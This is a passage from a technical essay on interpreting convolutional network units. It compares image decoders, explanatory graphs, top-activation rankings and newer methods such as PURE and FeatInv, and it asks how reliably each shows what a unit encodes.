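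The decoder's clearest advantage is speed. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method needed about 60 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, or about 6 seconds on a graphics card, given the tenfold speed-up they reported. A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds on a graphics card, which is about 1,200 times faster. However, a separate decoder has to be trained for each layer of each network. This is a real drawback for explanatory graphs, since most of them describe networks that specialise in a single kind of animal, and strictly speaking each of those networks needs its own decoder.

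### Decoding an explanatory graph

Zhang and colleagues used the graph to match every node to a unit for one photograph. They kept the 10 percent of nodes with the highest inference scores and set all responses in the CNN's feature maps to zero except those of the units matched to these nodes. Then they ran the filtered feature map for the graph's second layer through an up-convolutional decoder.

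This keeps very little of the feature map. In VGG-16, the second graph layer corresponds to the 10th convolutional layer. For an input image 224 pixels wide, each of that layer's 512 filters produces a 28 by 28 feature map, for a total of 401,408 responses. The graph has 20,480 nodes in this layer. If the 10 percent applies within the layer, 2,048 of them remain. Each node keeps a single unit, and several nodes can share a unit, so at most 2,048 responses remain, or about 0.5 percent. That is an average of at most four per filter, or fewer than three per grid position, compared with 512 per position in the complete map.

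The description could also mean that the 10 percent applies to the whole graph, in which case as many as 6,144 responses, or 1.5 percent, could remain in this layer. Both percentages probably exaggerate the loss, because many of the 401,408 responses are already zero and the inference score favours strong ones.

Zhang and colleagues concluded from the resulting pictures that the nodes represent the appearance of the foreground and ignore background noise and trivial details. They also took the pictures as a reminder that the graph records only the main parts in a CNN's convolutional layers and is a lossy compression of the network. By 2021 the group was describing the information loss as considerable.

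These conclusions are plausible, but they rest on a handful of examples. The group measured the nodes' purity and location instability but did not test the decoded images numerically, for example by measuring reconstruction error. Their figure compares the decoded images only with the original photographs, which makes it hard to tell what the filtering did. Images decoded from complete convolutional layers of AlexNet are near copies of the input, so an image decoded from the complete 10th layer of VGG-16 would probably also keep much of the background. Including that image would have separated the effect of the filtering from the limits of the decoder.

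It would also help to decode the 2,048 strongest responses in the layer, whether or not they belong to a node. If the result looked much like the group's pictures, the graph would be contributing little to keeping the foreground. Strong responses may already be more common on the animal, especially in photographs cropped to it.

There is a subtler problem with setting responses to zero. In an ordinary feature map, a zero means that the filter found nothing at that position. In a filtered map, it can also mean that the graph did not select the response. The decoder has no way of telling these apart. Mahendran and Vedaldi avoid the problem in their version of inversion by optimisation, which can match a chosen part of a code and ignore the rest:

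‖(Φ(x) − Φ₀) ⊙ M‖² / ‖Φ₀ ⊙ M‖²

The mask M has a 1 for each response to match and a 0 for each response to ignore, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The ignored responses can take any value, so the image depends only on the selected responses and the hand-made penalty. The image therefore comes closer to showing what a set of nodes encodes.

One could also train the decoder on filtered maps. The fullest description by Zhang and colleagues suggests that they trained theirs on ordinary feature maps and applied the filtering afterwards. Hardly any photograph would produce a map in which 99.5 percent of the responses are zero, so the decoder has no real photographs to average for such a map, and it is unclear what its output represents. A decoder trained on filtered maps would learn the average of all the photographs that produce the same selected responses. Blur would then mean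 the same thing for a node as it does for a layer.

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the decoder reconstructs the image regions of the nodes, but in the 2021 version they wrote that it reconstructs the input image. The newer wording is more accurate because the decoder produces one complete picture from all the selected nodes together, rather than a separate region for each.

### What a decoder adds to crops

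The best reason to use a decoder is that it can leave out details the nodes don't encode. Every crop of a horse's ear shows the colour of the fur, whether or not the network responds to it. A decoder trained with squared error averages over whatever the activations don't determine. If the selected nodes carry no information about colour, the decoded ear should be a mixture of the usual fur colours, but if they do, a black horse's ear should come out black.

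A decoder also shows what a set of nodes preserves jointly. A reader can't tell from nine crops of an ear and nine crops of a muzzle whether the two nodes together determine the angle of the head. A decoded picture might show this, because the decoder can combine the positions and strengths of all the selected responses. This suits explanatory graphs well, because their nodes are supposed to work as an arrangement of parts.

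Once trained, a decoder doesn't need to search a dataset, so gaps in a collection of photographs matter less. It needs only the activations from one photograph, which can be one the CNN got wrong.

A decoder can also take activations that did not come from a photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox interpolated between the codes of two images and decoded the results. With CONV5 the output looked like one image laid over the other, while with FC6 the first image changed smoothly into the second. This suggests that the two layers organise information quite differently, which ranking real images would not have revealed. However, a decoder can give strange results for activations unlike those it was trained on, and this risk also applies to filtered feature maps.

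Zhang and colleagues also objected to generating an image by increasing a unit's response. They argued that if a filter responds to several patterns, this method shows only one of them or produces a chaotic image. Decoding the filtered map doesn't require choosing one pattern, because all the selected responses contribute to the image.

### Comparing encoders by their reconstructions

Researchers have recently returned to decoders to study vision transformers. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) used the same basic method as Dosovitskiy and Brox, keeping the encoder fixed and training a decoder to minimize squared pixel error. Their decoder has four transformer blocks followed by layers that enlarge the result, and they trained it on 115,000 photographs.

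They mainly compare two families of encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP learned only to match images with their captions. SigLIP2 also learned to write captions and to predict hidden parts of images, among other tasks. If SigLIP2's activations give better reconstructions, its training probably made it keep more information about the image.

SigLIP2's features gave better reconstructions than SigLIP's at all four image resolutions tested. To score a reconstruction, the researchers passed it and the original photograph through a third network and measured how similar the two outputs were. They did this once with a CLIP model and once with a SigLIP2 model. Scoring with SigLIP2 might favour SigLIP2's features, but the CLIP scores led to the same conclusion. A difference in training data slightly complicates the comparison, because SigLIP used only the English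 part of a collection that SigLIP2 used in many languages.

The size of the code cannot explain the difference. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, both encoders produce 14 × 14 × 768 values, or 150,528, which is exactly the number of colour values in the image. The code could in principle store the whole image, so any information is lost because of what the encoder learned.

Allakhverdov and colleagues also tested how changing the activations affects the decoded picture. They made copies of 1,024 photographs with the red and blue channels swapped. They then calculated a single orthogonal matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles, to map the originals' activations at every position to those of the copies as closely as possible. When they applied Q to the activations of new photographs and decoded the result, the colours were swapped. The pictures looked almost identical to those decoded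 from photographs whose channels had been swapped directly.

This is good evidence that the decoder responds to structure in the activations. It had not seen the edits during training, so it could not have learned to imitate them. A similar experiment could work for graph nodes. Someone could move an ear node's response a few positions to the left, decode the feature map and check whether the ear moves.

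The experiments cover only vision transformers, and the researchers name modern CNNs as a next step. They warn that the decoder may produce inconsistent or implausible pictures when the edited activations differ too much from those in its training data. Zeroing more than 99 percent of a feature map is a much more drastic change than a colour swap, which changes the activations at every position but leaves them looking like those of a complete photograph.

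### Representation autoencoders

The largest recent improvements come from image generation. Many image generators produce the code of an autoencoder, whose decoder turns it into an image. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, replaced the usual encoder with a general-purpose image encoder that other researchers had trained. They kept that encoder fixed and trained only a decoder, so their representation autoencoder closely resembles the 2015 method.

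Zheng and colleagues found that images reconstructed from three fixed encoders had better rFID scores than those from SD-VAE, a widely used autoencoder trained for reconstruction. Many researchers had assumed that fixed encoders like these keep the content of an image but lose its details. rFID compares the overall statistics of reconstructed and real images, and lower is better. SD-VAE scored 0.62, SigLIP2 0.53, DINOv2 0.49 and MAE 0.16. MAE's lead is not very surprising, because it was originally trained to fill in missing parts of images.

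Reconstructions also depend on the decoder. With the DINOv2 encoder unchanged, a larger decoder improved the score from 0.58 to 0.49, which is more than the difference between the SigLIP2 and DINOv2 scores. Comparisons of encoders, or of sets of graph nodes, by their reconstructions should therefore use the same decoder design throughout.

*Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that the reconstructions still lagged behind those of specialised autoencoders. The original version decodes only the encoder's last layer. Singh and colleagues decoded the sum of the last K layers instead, which greatly improved the reconstructions without changing the encoder. This agrees with the results from AlexNet, where fine detail faded in the later layers. Summing layers is less helpful for finding out what a particular layer encodes, because a picture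 decoded from the sum of 23 layers doesn't show which of them supplied a detail.

These newer pictures also need a different interpretation, because Zheng and colleagues did not train their decoder on squared error. They combined absolute pixel error with a measure of perceptual similarity and an adversarial term, which rewards images that another network cannot distinguish from real ones. The best output is therefore no longer the expected pre-image. For the pixel that is white in 75 percent of the pre-images, absolute error alone is lowest when the output is the median, which is pure white. The adversarial term also discourages grey, since a blurred average doesn't look like a real photograph. The picture is sharper, but it is wrong about that pixel a quarter of the time, and the viewer can no longer see the uncertainty as blur.

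## Whether the strongest activations show everything a node encodes

Dosovitskiy and Brox found that the many small values in AlexNet's last layer mattered more to a decoded picture than the five largest ones. Crops, however, show a node only where its inference score is highest. If the node also responds more weakly to something else, photographs of that thing will rank too low to be examined.

Suppose a node scores about 8 on 100 photographs of a horse's ear, about 4 on 300 photographs in which a cloth bonnet covers the ear, and close to zero on all others. The top nine crops all show bare ears, and so do the top ninety. Yet the bonnet photographs account for 1,200 of the node's total score of 2,000. The purity test would miss them too, because it stops at 30 percent of the total, which the 75 highest-scoring ear photographs are enough to reach. Nine crops drawn at random from the 400 photographs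 would include about seven bonnets.

In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) give an example from ResNet-50, though it concerns a whole filter and not a graph node. They treat each filter as one neuron and average its feature map to get a single activation per image. Neuron 136 in the network's last block responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and less strongly to dog-like animals. The two may be related, since huskies often appear in photographs of snow, but anyone who saw only the top images would call the neuron a snow detector and miss the dogs.

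A neuron's weaker activations sometimes reflect the same concept as its strongest ones. Neuron 140 in the same block responds to birds over most of its range, and only the type of bird changes with the activation.

### How much of a neuron's effect the top images cover

Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much of a neuron's influence on the network comes from its top images. They set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded what happened to the network's answers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The neuron's impact on an image is

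I = (ΔAcc − ΔL) / 2

Here ΔAcc is the change in accuracy the neuron causes on that image, as a fraction of the network's total accuracy. ΔL is the corresponding change in the loss, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the right answer. A positive I means the neuron helps. They then ranked the images by activation, added up the absolute values of I for the top-ranked images, and divided by the sum for all images.

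| Top images | Share of all images | Share of impact, first layer | Share of impact, last block | Share of impact, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| 25,000 | 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

A top-15 image matters nearly nine times as much as an average image, so the strongest activations deserve extra attention, but there are very few of them. In the first layer, though, a top-15 image matters a little less than twice as much as an average one.

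The top images could still be representative despite these numbers. Fifteen ears can represent ten thousand images well if the rest also show ears, so low coverage only means that someone has to check the others. Setting a neuron to zero also removes its average activation, which is usually above zero and which later layers may rely on. Some of the impact on middling images could therefore come from removing that baseline and not from anything the neuron detected there. Replacing the activation with its average would be a fairer test.

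Oikarinen and Weng's solution is to describe a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts. The description of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. They fit the weights on images from the whole activation range. To predict the activation on a new image, they multiply each weight by the probability that the image contains the concept and add the results. When the predicted activations replaced the real ones inside the network, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. The same principle would work for pictures of a node, with examples chosen from the whole range.

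### Separate nodes for weaker peaks

Zhang and colleagues made a similar objection to Network Dissection, a 2017 method by David Bau and colleagues that compares a filter's activations with labelled image regions. Network Dissection uses only the highest 0.5 percent of the filter's activations. Zhang and colleagues argue that the explanatory graph can also explain "relatively weak activations" because it divides each filter among many nodes.

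The top 0.5 percent of activations covers far fewer units than the graph can match. In the 13th convolutional layer of VGG-16, each filter has a 14 by 14 feature map, or 196 units, for an input 224 pixels wide. The top 0.5 percent is therefore about one unit per photograph on average. The graph has 20 nodes for each filter, so it can match up to 20 units in every photograph, or about 10 percent. In the 10th layer, the top 0.5 percent averages about 4 units per photograph, and the graph can match up to 40.

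This solves the problem the graph was built for, since a horse's neck is no longer ranked against the head. But the same problem recurs within each node, because the published crops are the node's highest-scoring ones, and the tests of purity and location instability also use its highest-scoring photographs. The graph cannot give the bonnet a separate node because it is in the same place as the ear.

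Textures are probably the most common case. Zhang and colleagues concede that textures are still hard to separate from a filter's other responses. Fur, for example, covers most of the animal, so it has no steady offset from the face or any other part. The graph's dummy source for noise accounts for much of the response to fur, but not for fur that lies where a node's part is expected. Suppose the filter responds with 8 to an ear and with 3 to fur. If the ear is out of sight and there is fur at its expected position, the node matches the fur with a score of about 3, so that crop ranks far below the ears. Even a location test that included this crop would not reveal the error, because the fur is exactly where the ear should be.

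Checking whether a node's strongest activations show everything it encodes would take almost no extra work. The graph already yields a score for every photograph, so a figure could show three crops from the top of a node's ranking, three from the upper quarter and three from the middle. Low-scoring crops would often show irrelevant things because the part is missing from the photograph, so readers would need to see the scores alongside the crops.

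### Grouping top images by their causes

Another way to split a mixed neuron is to look at which neurons in the layer below activate it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, did this for neurons in the second-to-last layer of three residual networks. They took the 100 images that activate a neuron most and calculated, for each image and each neuron i in the layer below,

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · ∂A/∂Aᵢ

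where A is the activation of the neuron they want to explain and Aᵢ is that of the lower neuron. The product estimates how much the lower neuron contributed to A.

One neuron in Dreyer and colleagues' study responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. If the layer below had one neuron for fur and one for parallel lines, a dog might give contributions of 2 and 0.1, and a maze 0.1 and 1.8. The two images may activate the neuron about equally, but their lists of contributions are very different. Dreyer and colleagues sorted these lists into two groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, and treated each group as a "virtual" neuron. They split another neuron the same way, into one virtual neuron for lipsticks and one for boars.

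To judge the groups, they cropped the images to the relevant part and measured the distances between the crops with CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. In a good grouping, each crop is close to the others in its group and far from those in other groups. PURE did better than an earlier method that clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly by their appearance with the DINOv2 encoder. The same trends held with three, four and five groups.

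The earlier method probably does worse because a layer's activations reflect everything in the image. For example, one neuron responds to vegetation on the horizon, and clustering by activations can separate two of its images because one contains an airplane and the other a boat. The contributions Rᵢ are specific to the neuron, so the airplane and boat affect them much less.

PURE's k-means step returns two groups whether or not the neuron has two meanings, so someone still has to check whether the groups differ. Dreyer and colleagues use CLIP distances in place of human judgement, which they leave to future work. PURE also starts from the top 100 images. In the bonnet example, all of these show bare ears, so PURE would divide the ears into two groups and miss the bonnets. It can assign a new image to the nearest group, but a meaning that activates the neuron more weakly has no group of its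 own.

If bonnets did reach the top 100, PURE could probably separate them from ears, because cloth and fur should activate different neurons in the layer below. The explanatory graph could not, because it separates by position. But it can find the head and the neck in the same photograph and match them to different nodes, while PURE puts each image in a single group.

### Rewriting the network

Hesse and colleagues went further and changed the network itself, splitting one filter into several. They start from class labels instead of top images. A filter is a candidate if it contributes substantially to the network's output for at least two classes. For each of those classes, they average the contributions of the filters in the layer below over all the training images. If the cosine similarity between the two averages is below 0.5, they count the filter as polysemantic. For the filter that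 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers, the similarity was 0.47, just below the threshold.

They then sort the filter's incoming connections by whether they matter mainly for clocks, mainly for cauliflowers, or for neither in particular. Call the contributions of these groups a, b and s, so that the original activation is a + b + s. One new filter computes a + s, another computes b + s, and a residual filter computes s alone. The network adds the first two and subtracts the residual:

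(a + s) + (b + s) − s = a + b + s

The method recovers the original activation and leaves the network's output unchanged. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the activations they split.

The split works well by the researchers' own measure. They tested it on all the polysemantic filters they had found in ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, using images not used to make the split. The two new filters averaged 114 and 125 percent of the original activation on images of their own class, and −9 and −21 percent on images of the other class. The residual was close to zero.

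PURE's virtual neurons are not part of the network, so generating an image that activates one is hard. Hesse and colleagues could generate such images for their new filters. The image for the clock filter still showed faint traces of cauliflower, perhaps because the two filters share the connections in s.

Because the method uses class labels, it can detect a second meaning that activates a filter too weakly to reach the top of a ranking, as long as that meaning matters for some class. However, relying on labels makes the method unsuitable for the mixtures that explanatory graphs were designed to separate. A horse's head and neck both belong to the class "horse", so the labels would provide no basis for splitting a filter that responds to both. The graph has the opposite limitation because it needs parts that keep a steady arrangement, which clocks and cauliflowers lack. Hesse and colleagues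 have applied their method only to pairs of concepts, and expect it to work better in later layers, where filters correspond more closely to classes.

### Ranking by relevance

A simpler change is to rank examples by a different quantity. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose choosing examples by relevance, which measures how much a unit contributed to the network's prediction. They call this relevance maximization.

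Suppose a filter has an activation of 9 on striped curtains and 4 on zebras, but the network uses it only to recognise zebras. Ranking images by activation puts the curtains first, while ranking them by relevance to the class "zebra" puts the zebras first, which is more useful for understanding how the network uses the filter. For neuron 136, ranking by relevance to a dog breed might show the dogs that are missing from its strongest activations.

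Ranking by relevance still shows only the top examples, so it changes the selection bias without removing it. The zebra ranking could hide the curtains just as completely, even though the filter also responds to them. Showing both rankings would make sense, with a separate relevance ranking for each class that uses the filter.

A filter has many activations per image, so ranking images by activation requires choosing how to turn them into one score. Achtibat and colleagues point out that summing them can give a low total when some are negative. For example, a feature map with one peak of 8 and 195 units at −0.1 adds up to −11.5, although the filter clearly detected something. Taking the maximum avoids this, but ignores how much of the image the pattern covers. An explanatory graph matches each node to one unit, so it doesn't need to combine activations.

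### The number and range of examples

People who judge whether a unit has a single meaning also have to decide how many images to look at. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, tested how this choice affects the judgment for neurons in transformer-based vision models. They showed GPT-5.4 between 2 and 50 of a neuron's top images, with maps of where the neuron activated, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. Fewer neurons passed as the number of images increased, but the decline began to level off at around 20 images.

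Simple arithmetic explains most of this. If one in ten of a neuron's top images shows something different, a random selection of k of them has a 0.9ᵏ chance of missing it, which is 81 percent for 2 images, 39 percent for 9, 12 percent for 20 and 0.5 percent for 50. So the usual nine images would miss such a minority quite often. This assumes that the exceptions are scattered through the top of the ranking. If they all lie lower down, as the bonnets do, a longer list helps only once it reaches them. Dravid and colleagues ranked 50,000 images, so even their longest list covers only the top 0.1 percent.

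They also compared neurons that recur in independently trained models with neurons that don't. The recurring neurons passed more often, and the gap stayed stable regardless of how many images they showed. Comparing groups of units therefore seems safer than estimating how many units have a single meaning, which is mildly reassuring for the purity comparison between nodes and raw filters.

Dravid and colleagues checked the judge by having it predict which new images would activate a neuron. The test images were the five that ranked just below the 20 it had seen, plus five from the bottom half of the ranking. This is a sensible check on whether the judge understood the top images, but it leaves out the images between the 25th and the middle of the ranking, where a weaker second meaning would appear.

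Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared two scores that use different parts of the range. They studied sparse autoencoder features in vision transformers. Their autointerpretability score comes from a language model that reads captions of image patches. It sees five top images and describes the feature, then predicts the feature's activations on five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The monosemanticity score uses all n images:

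MS = Σ aᵢ aⱼ sᵢⱼ / (n(n − 1))

The sum runs over all pairs of different images. Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i, scaled to between 0 and 1, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of images i and j as measured by another network.

The two scores did not correlate across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. They also led to opposite conclusions about whether sparse autoencoders help. In the final layer of the vision model DINO, the autoencoder's features had a higher autointerpretability score than the raw neurons (0.35 compared with 0.28) but a lower monosemanticity score (0.050 compared with 0.060). Both differences had the same direction in the three earlier layers tested, although the comparison in those layers left out most of the raw neurons because the correlation was undefined.

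The formula itself could explain the features' low scores, even if the features are no worse below the top of their range. It divides by the number of pairs, not by their total weight, so a feature that activates on few images gets a low score even if those images are identical. A feature that activates fully on 10 identical images out of 1,000 scores about 0.0001, while one that activates at 0.5 on every image, with an average similarity of 0.2, scores 0.05. The score therefore penalizes sparse features for activating rarely, which they are supposed to do. The study shows that the choice of score can reverse a conclusion, but it doesn't isolate the effect of looking beyond the top images.

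### Networks altered to mislead

Someone can also deliberately make top images misleading. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained existing CNNs to completely change which images most activated the filters in a chosen layer. Most of the filters ended up with the same top images, which made the images useless for telling the filters apart. The networks' accuracy fell by less than 1 percent.

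In one layer of AlexNet, the ranking of images by activation was fairly similar in the original and altered networks, with a rank correlation of 0.75 (1 would mean an identical order). So the top of a ranking can change completely while most of the order remains. In another layer the correlation was −0.28, which suggests that the filters' behaviour there had changed much more broadly.

Nanfack and colleagues trained networks specifically to produce misleading top images, and nothing in their results suggests that normal training does this. They also altered filters and did not test graph nodes. Their result matters most when whoever supplies a network has a reason to disguise what it does. In that case, good accuracy and convincing crops are not enough to show what a filter responds to.

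## Whether a decoded picture comes from the nodes or from the decoder

Crops can leave out part of what a node responds to, but everything in them comes from a real photograph. A decoder, by contrast, has learned what images usually look like, and it uses this image prior to fill in whatever the activations don't determine. When a decoder produces a recognisable bird from a few selected responses, some of that bird may come from the decoder rather than the nodes.

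Zhang and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2018, writing that up-convolutional networks "cannot mathematically ensure" a faithful result. They thought that generating an image that maximises a unit's score was closer to the spirit of understanding a CNN. The 2021 version of their paper omits the remark but still uses the same kind of decoder and the same filtering.

The remark was correct. The training objective only compares the decoder's output with photographs, so the output need not reproduce the original activations when fed back into the CNN. This doesn't show that the pictures are wrong. There is a fair amount of evidence on how much a decoder adds, though none of it concerns graph nodes.

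### What the image prior fills in

The clearest evidence comes from image features that contain no colour. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed three older, hand-designed features (HOG, SIFT and LBP) from grey versions of photographs and trained decoders to produce the colour originals. The decoders often got the colours of sky, sea, grass and trees right, but they left some areas grey, including people in one photograph, and occasionally produced the wrong colour.

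We would expect this from a decoder that outputs the average of all images consistent with its input. Grass is nearly always green, so its average is green, while clothes can be any colour and average to something greyish. A strong colour in a decoded picture can therefore mean that the activations specify it, or just that objects of that kind usually have that colour.

Training a second decoder doesn't show whether a decoded picture comes from the nodes or from the decoder. The decoders for the three kinds of features usually produced the same colours, presumably because they were all trained on the same photographs.

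Details that look like the decoder's guesses can still come from the features. HOG features are normalised and should not record absolute brightness, yet the decoder recovered it well. To check whether some absolute brightness was getting through the normalisation, Dosovitskiy and Brox multiplied the input image by 10 or 0.1, which hardly changed the result. They suggest that the decoder works out which regions are dark partly by adding up the changes in brightness across the image. If so, the features did contain the information, but indirectly.

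Allakhverdov and colleagues treat the quality of a reconstruction as "a direct measure" of how much information an encoder preserves, but quality also depends on the reconstruction method. On HOG features, Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder had a normalised error of 0.24, while two earlier methods had errors of 0.61 and 0.63. A single low error therefore doesn't show how much of the reconstruction came from the features.

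### Pictures from random activations

Dosovitskiy and Brox also decoded activations that came from no image. They drew each activation in a layer of AlexNet independently from its distribution over 4,096 images, while keeping the usual share of zeros. The results had low contrast, so they doubled the values.

Random activations for the fully connected layers produced somewhat realistic images. Those for CONV5, the last convolutional layer, looked more like abstract art.

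This is mildly reassuring for explanatory graphs, because Zhang and colleagues decoded a convolutional layer. If AlexNet is a good guide, a decoder for such a layer can't easily turn random responses into a bird-shaped image, so the overall layout of a decoded bird probably comes from the activations. It is less certain that the colour and plumage do. The decoder's prior would also be stronger if the decoder had learned only from photographs of birds, because almost any output might then look a bit like a bird.

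The problem is much worse with modern image generators, as research on brain decoding shows. Researchers in this field try to reconstruct what a person saw or imagined from recordings of brain activity. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) describes how the recording may determine only the category of the image while a diffusion model, a generator that turns noise into an image step by step, fills in the details. The result looks like a photograph whether or not its details come from the recording. *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024) traces part of the problem to an earlier step, in which the model that translates brain activity into image features becomes specialised to its training examples. *Seeing Without Seeing* (Zhang, Liang and Zhou, 2026) notes that researchers have even obtained convincing reconstructions from randomised brain data by generating images repeatedly and selecting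 among them afterwards.

The graph's decoder seems unlikely to produce errors on that scale, because a CNN's activations are far less noisy than a brain scan and an up-convolutional decoder is a much weaker generator than a diffusion model.

### Decoding a map that is mostly zeros

Zhang and colleagues do not mention training their decoder on filtered feature maps, so its behaviour on them is unverified. Filtering removes about 99.5 percent of the responses, which also reduces the map's Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of its squared responses). The norm would fall to √0.005, or 7 percent of its original value, if the remaining responses were of typical size, and to 21 percent if they were three times that size. When Dosovitskiy and Brox removed activations from AlexNet's layers, they scaled up the rest to restore the norm, because this worked best. Zhang and colleagues do not mention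 rescaling, and without it a picture could look flat or faint for reasons unrelated to the nodes.

The background is a particular worry because the decoder has to output something even where the filtering has removed every response, and that may well be a plain, blurry patch. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their pictures that the nodes ignore background noise. But if the decoder does fill empty areas this way, the blank background would only confirm that few of the selected nodes lie there, which the heat maps already show.

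### Removing activations from AlexNet

The closest evidence on how damaged activations affect a decoder's output again comes from Dosovitskiy and Brox. They altered the activations of AlexNet's layers and decoded them with networks trained on intact activations, which creates the same mismatch.

In one test, they kept only the sign of each activation and gave all of them the same size. In every layer except the last, FC8, activations are zero or positive, so this preserves which ones are active but not how strongly. In FC6 and FC7, the first two fully connected layers, this hardly affected the reconstructions. For the graph, this suggests that the exact strengths of the selected responses may not matter much, but that the pattern of active and inactive units, which the filtering changes drastically, matters a lot.

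Setting a random 50 percent of activations to zero did more damage than keeping only their signs, even in the layers where AlexNet was trained with the same kind of random removal. The graph's filtering removes far more than half of a map's responses, but not at random.

Removing the weakest 50 percent of the nonzero activations and giving the rest the same size was much less harmful than doing the same with a random 50 percent. For most layers, it even gave better results than keeping all the activations and giving them the same size. This is the most encouraging result for the graph, since a high inference score usually requires a strong response. But it shows that the weaker half is dispensable, which is little evidence that the top few percent would be enough. The inference score also depends on position, so the filtering can discard some of the strongest responses in the map.

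The apple test on FC8 suggests the opposite, because the five largest class outputs mattered so little to the picture. Those five are 0.5 percent of the 1,000 outputs, about the same share as in the filtered map. If convolutional layers behaved like FC8, their top nodes would carry only a small part of what the layer encodes about the image. Convolutional layers probably behave differently, because a strong response in one also marks a location in the image, whereas FC8 has one output per class and no spatial grid.

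More recently, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, used random noise instead of zeros. They added it to the activations of VGG19, a close relative of VGG-16, and recovered images by optimisation. In the lower to middle convolutional layers, recovery was nearly perfect even when the correlation between the noisy and original activations was only about 0.2.

A filtered map could have a similar correlation with the full one. If we ignore averages, the correlation is the square root of the share of the squared activation that remains, so a share of 4 percent would give a correlation of 0.2. But noise leaves some information about the original value in every response, and the optimisation can combine this information across hundreds of thousands of responses. Filtering sets the unselected responses to zero, which erases their original values. It keeps at most 2,048 responses,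 and these cannot determine the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224-pixel image nearly as well.

### Feeding the picture back into the network

The natural reply to the objection is to feed the decoded picture into the CNN and compare the resulting activations with the ones given to the decoder. If they agree, the picture is at least something the network would encode in this way.

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, measured both kinds of error for AlexNet. For FC6, their normalised errors were:

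| Method | Error in the image | Error in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Optimising the pixels to match the activations | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder trained with a perceptual similarity measure | 55% | 48% |

The pictures from the decoder trained on pixel error came closest to the original photograph but produced quite different activations. This can happen because a CNN responds differently to blurred pictures. Different activations therefore don't prove that the decoder added details the nodes don't encode.

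The perceptual measure gave a compromise between the two. Dosovitskiy and Brox also encoded and decoded its pictures several times in a row, and the pictures barely changed.

For an explanatory graph, the comparison should cover only the selected units. Even a faithful decoded picture of a bird will produce responses all over the feature map, so it can't match a map that is more than 99 percent zeros. Another sensible test would be to run the graph on the decoded picture and check whether the same nodes appear in the same places with similar scores. Zhang and colleagues did not report such a test.

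### FeatInv

*FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) makes this kind of agreement its main goal. Its method aims for a natural-looking image whose activations match those of the original photograph, even if the two images differ.

FeatInv starts from a pretrained diffusion model and leaves its weights fixed. A second network, a ControlNet, contains trainable copies of parts of the diffusion model and adds its outputs to those of the original parts. Its input is the feature map, resized from 7 × 7 × 2,048 to 32 × 32 × 320 in the case of ResNet-50. The text prompt is the same for every image and only asks for a high-quality picture. Training on ImageNet took about two days on two graphics cards. Different random seeds give different images for the same feature map, so a user can see some of the variation that an average would blur.

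Neukirch and colleagues tested it on 10,000 photographs and three networks, using each network's last feature map before pooling. They measured the cosine similarity between the original and re-encoded feature maps at each position and took the median. They also checked how often a network's top prediction for a photograph was among its top five for the generated image.

| Network | Cosine similarity | Top-five match | Top-five accuracy with the class name only |
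|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.40 | 87% | 89% |
| ConvNeXt | 0.61 | 94% | 92% |
| SwinV2 | 0.57 | 95% | 93% |

The last column comes from a baseline in which the diffusion model received a class name but no feature map. The networks classified those images as the intended class about as often. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because one treats the network's own prediction as the right answer and the other uses the class in the prompt. Still, a generator given only the class name could apparently achieve most of the top-five match.

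A cross-check between networks supports this reading. SwinV2 gave matching predictions for images generated from ResNet-50's activations as often as ResNet-50 did (87 percent). Neukirch and colleagues reasonably count this as robustness, but it also means that the match isn't specific to the network whose activations they decoded.

Cosine similarity is the more informative score. When FeatInv received only the average of each filter's feature map, without positions, the similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, although the images often still had the right general content. So the full feature maps influence more than the general content of the pictures. But a similarity of 0.40 is far from a close match, and it would help to know the typical value for two different photographs of the same class.

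Neukirch and colleagues also tested FeatInv on artificial feature maps, made by blending the maps of two photographs. Agreement after re-encoding was usually lowest at an equal mixture. Re-encoding can thus reveal a possible problem that isn't apparent from the generated image. They acknowledge that FeatInv can't detect feature maps outside its scope, and a filtered map would probably be one. FeatInv also needs separate training for each network and layer.

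### Many pictures with the same activations

Even if the agreement were perfect, the picture would be only one possible cause of the activations. There could be many others, and the nodes encode only what all the possible causes have in common.

Rousselot, Wendebourg and Köthe (2026), in *Show Me What You Don’t Know*, call the set of all images with the same activations a fiber. They sample from it by guiding a pretrained diffusion model towards images with a low fiber loss:

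L = ‖φ(x) − φ(x̃)‖²

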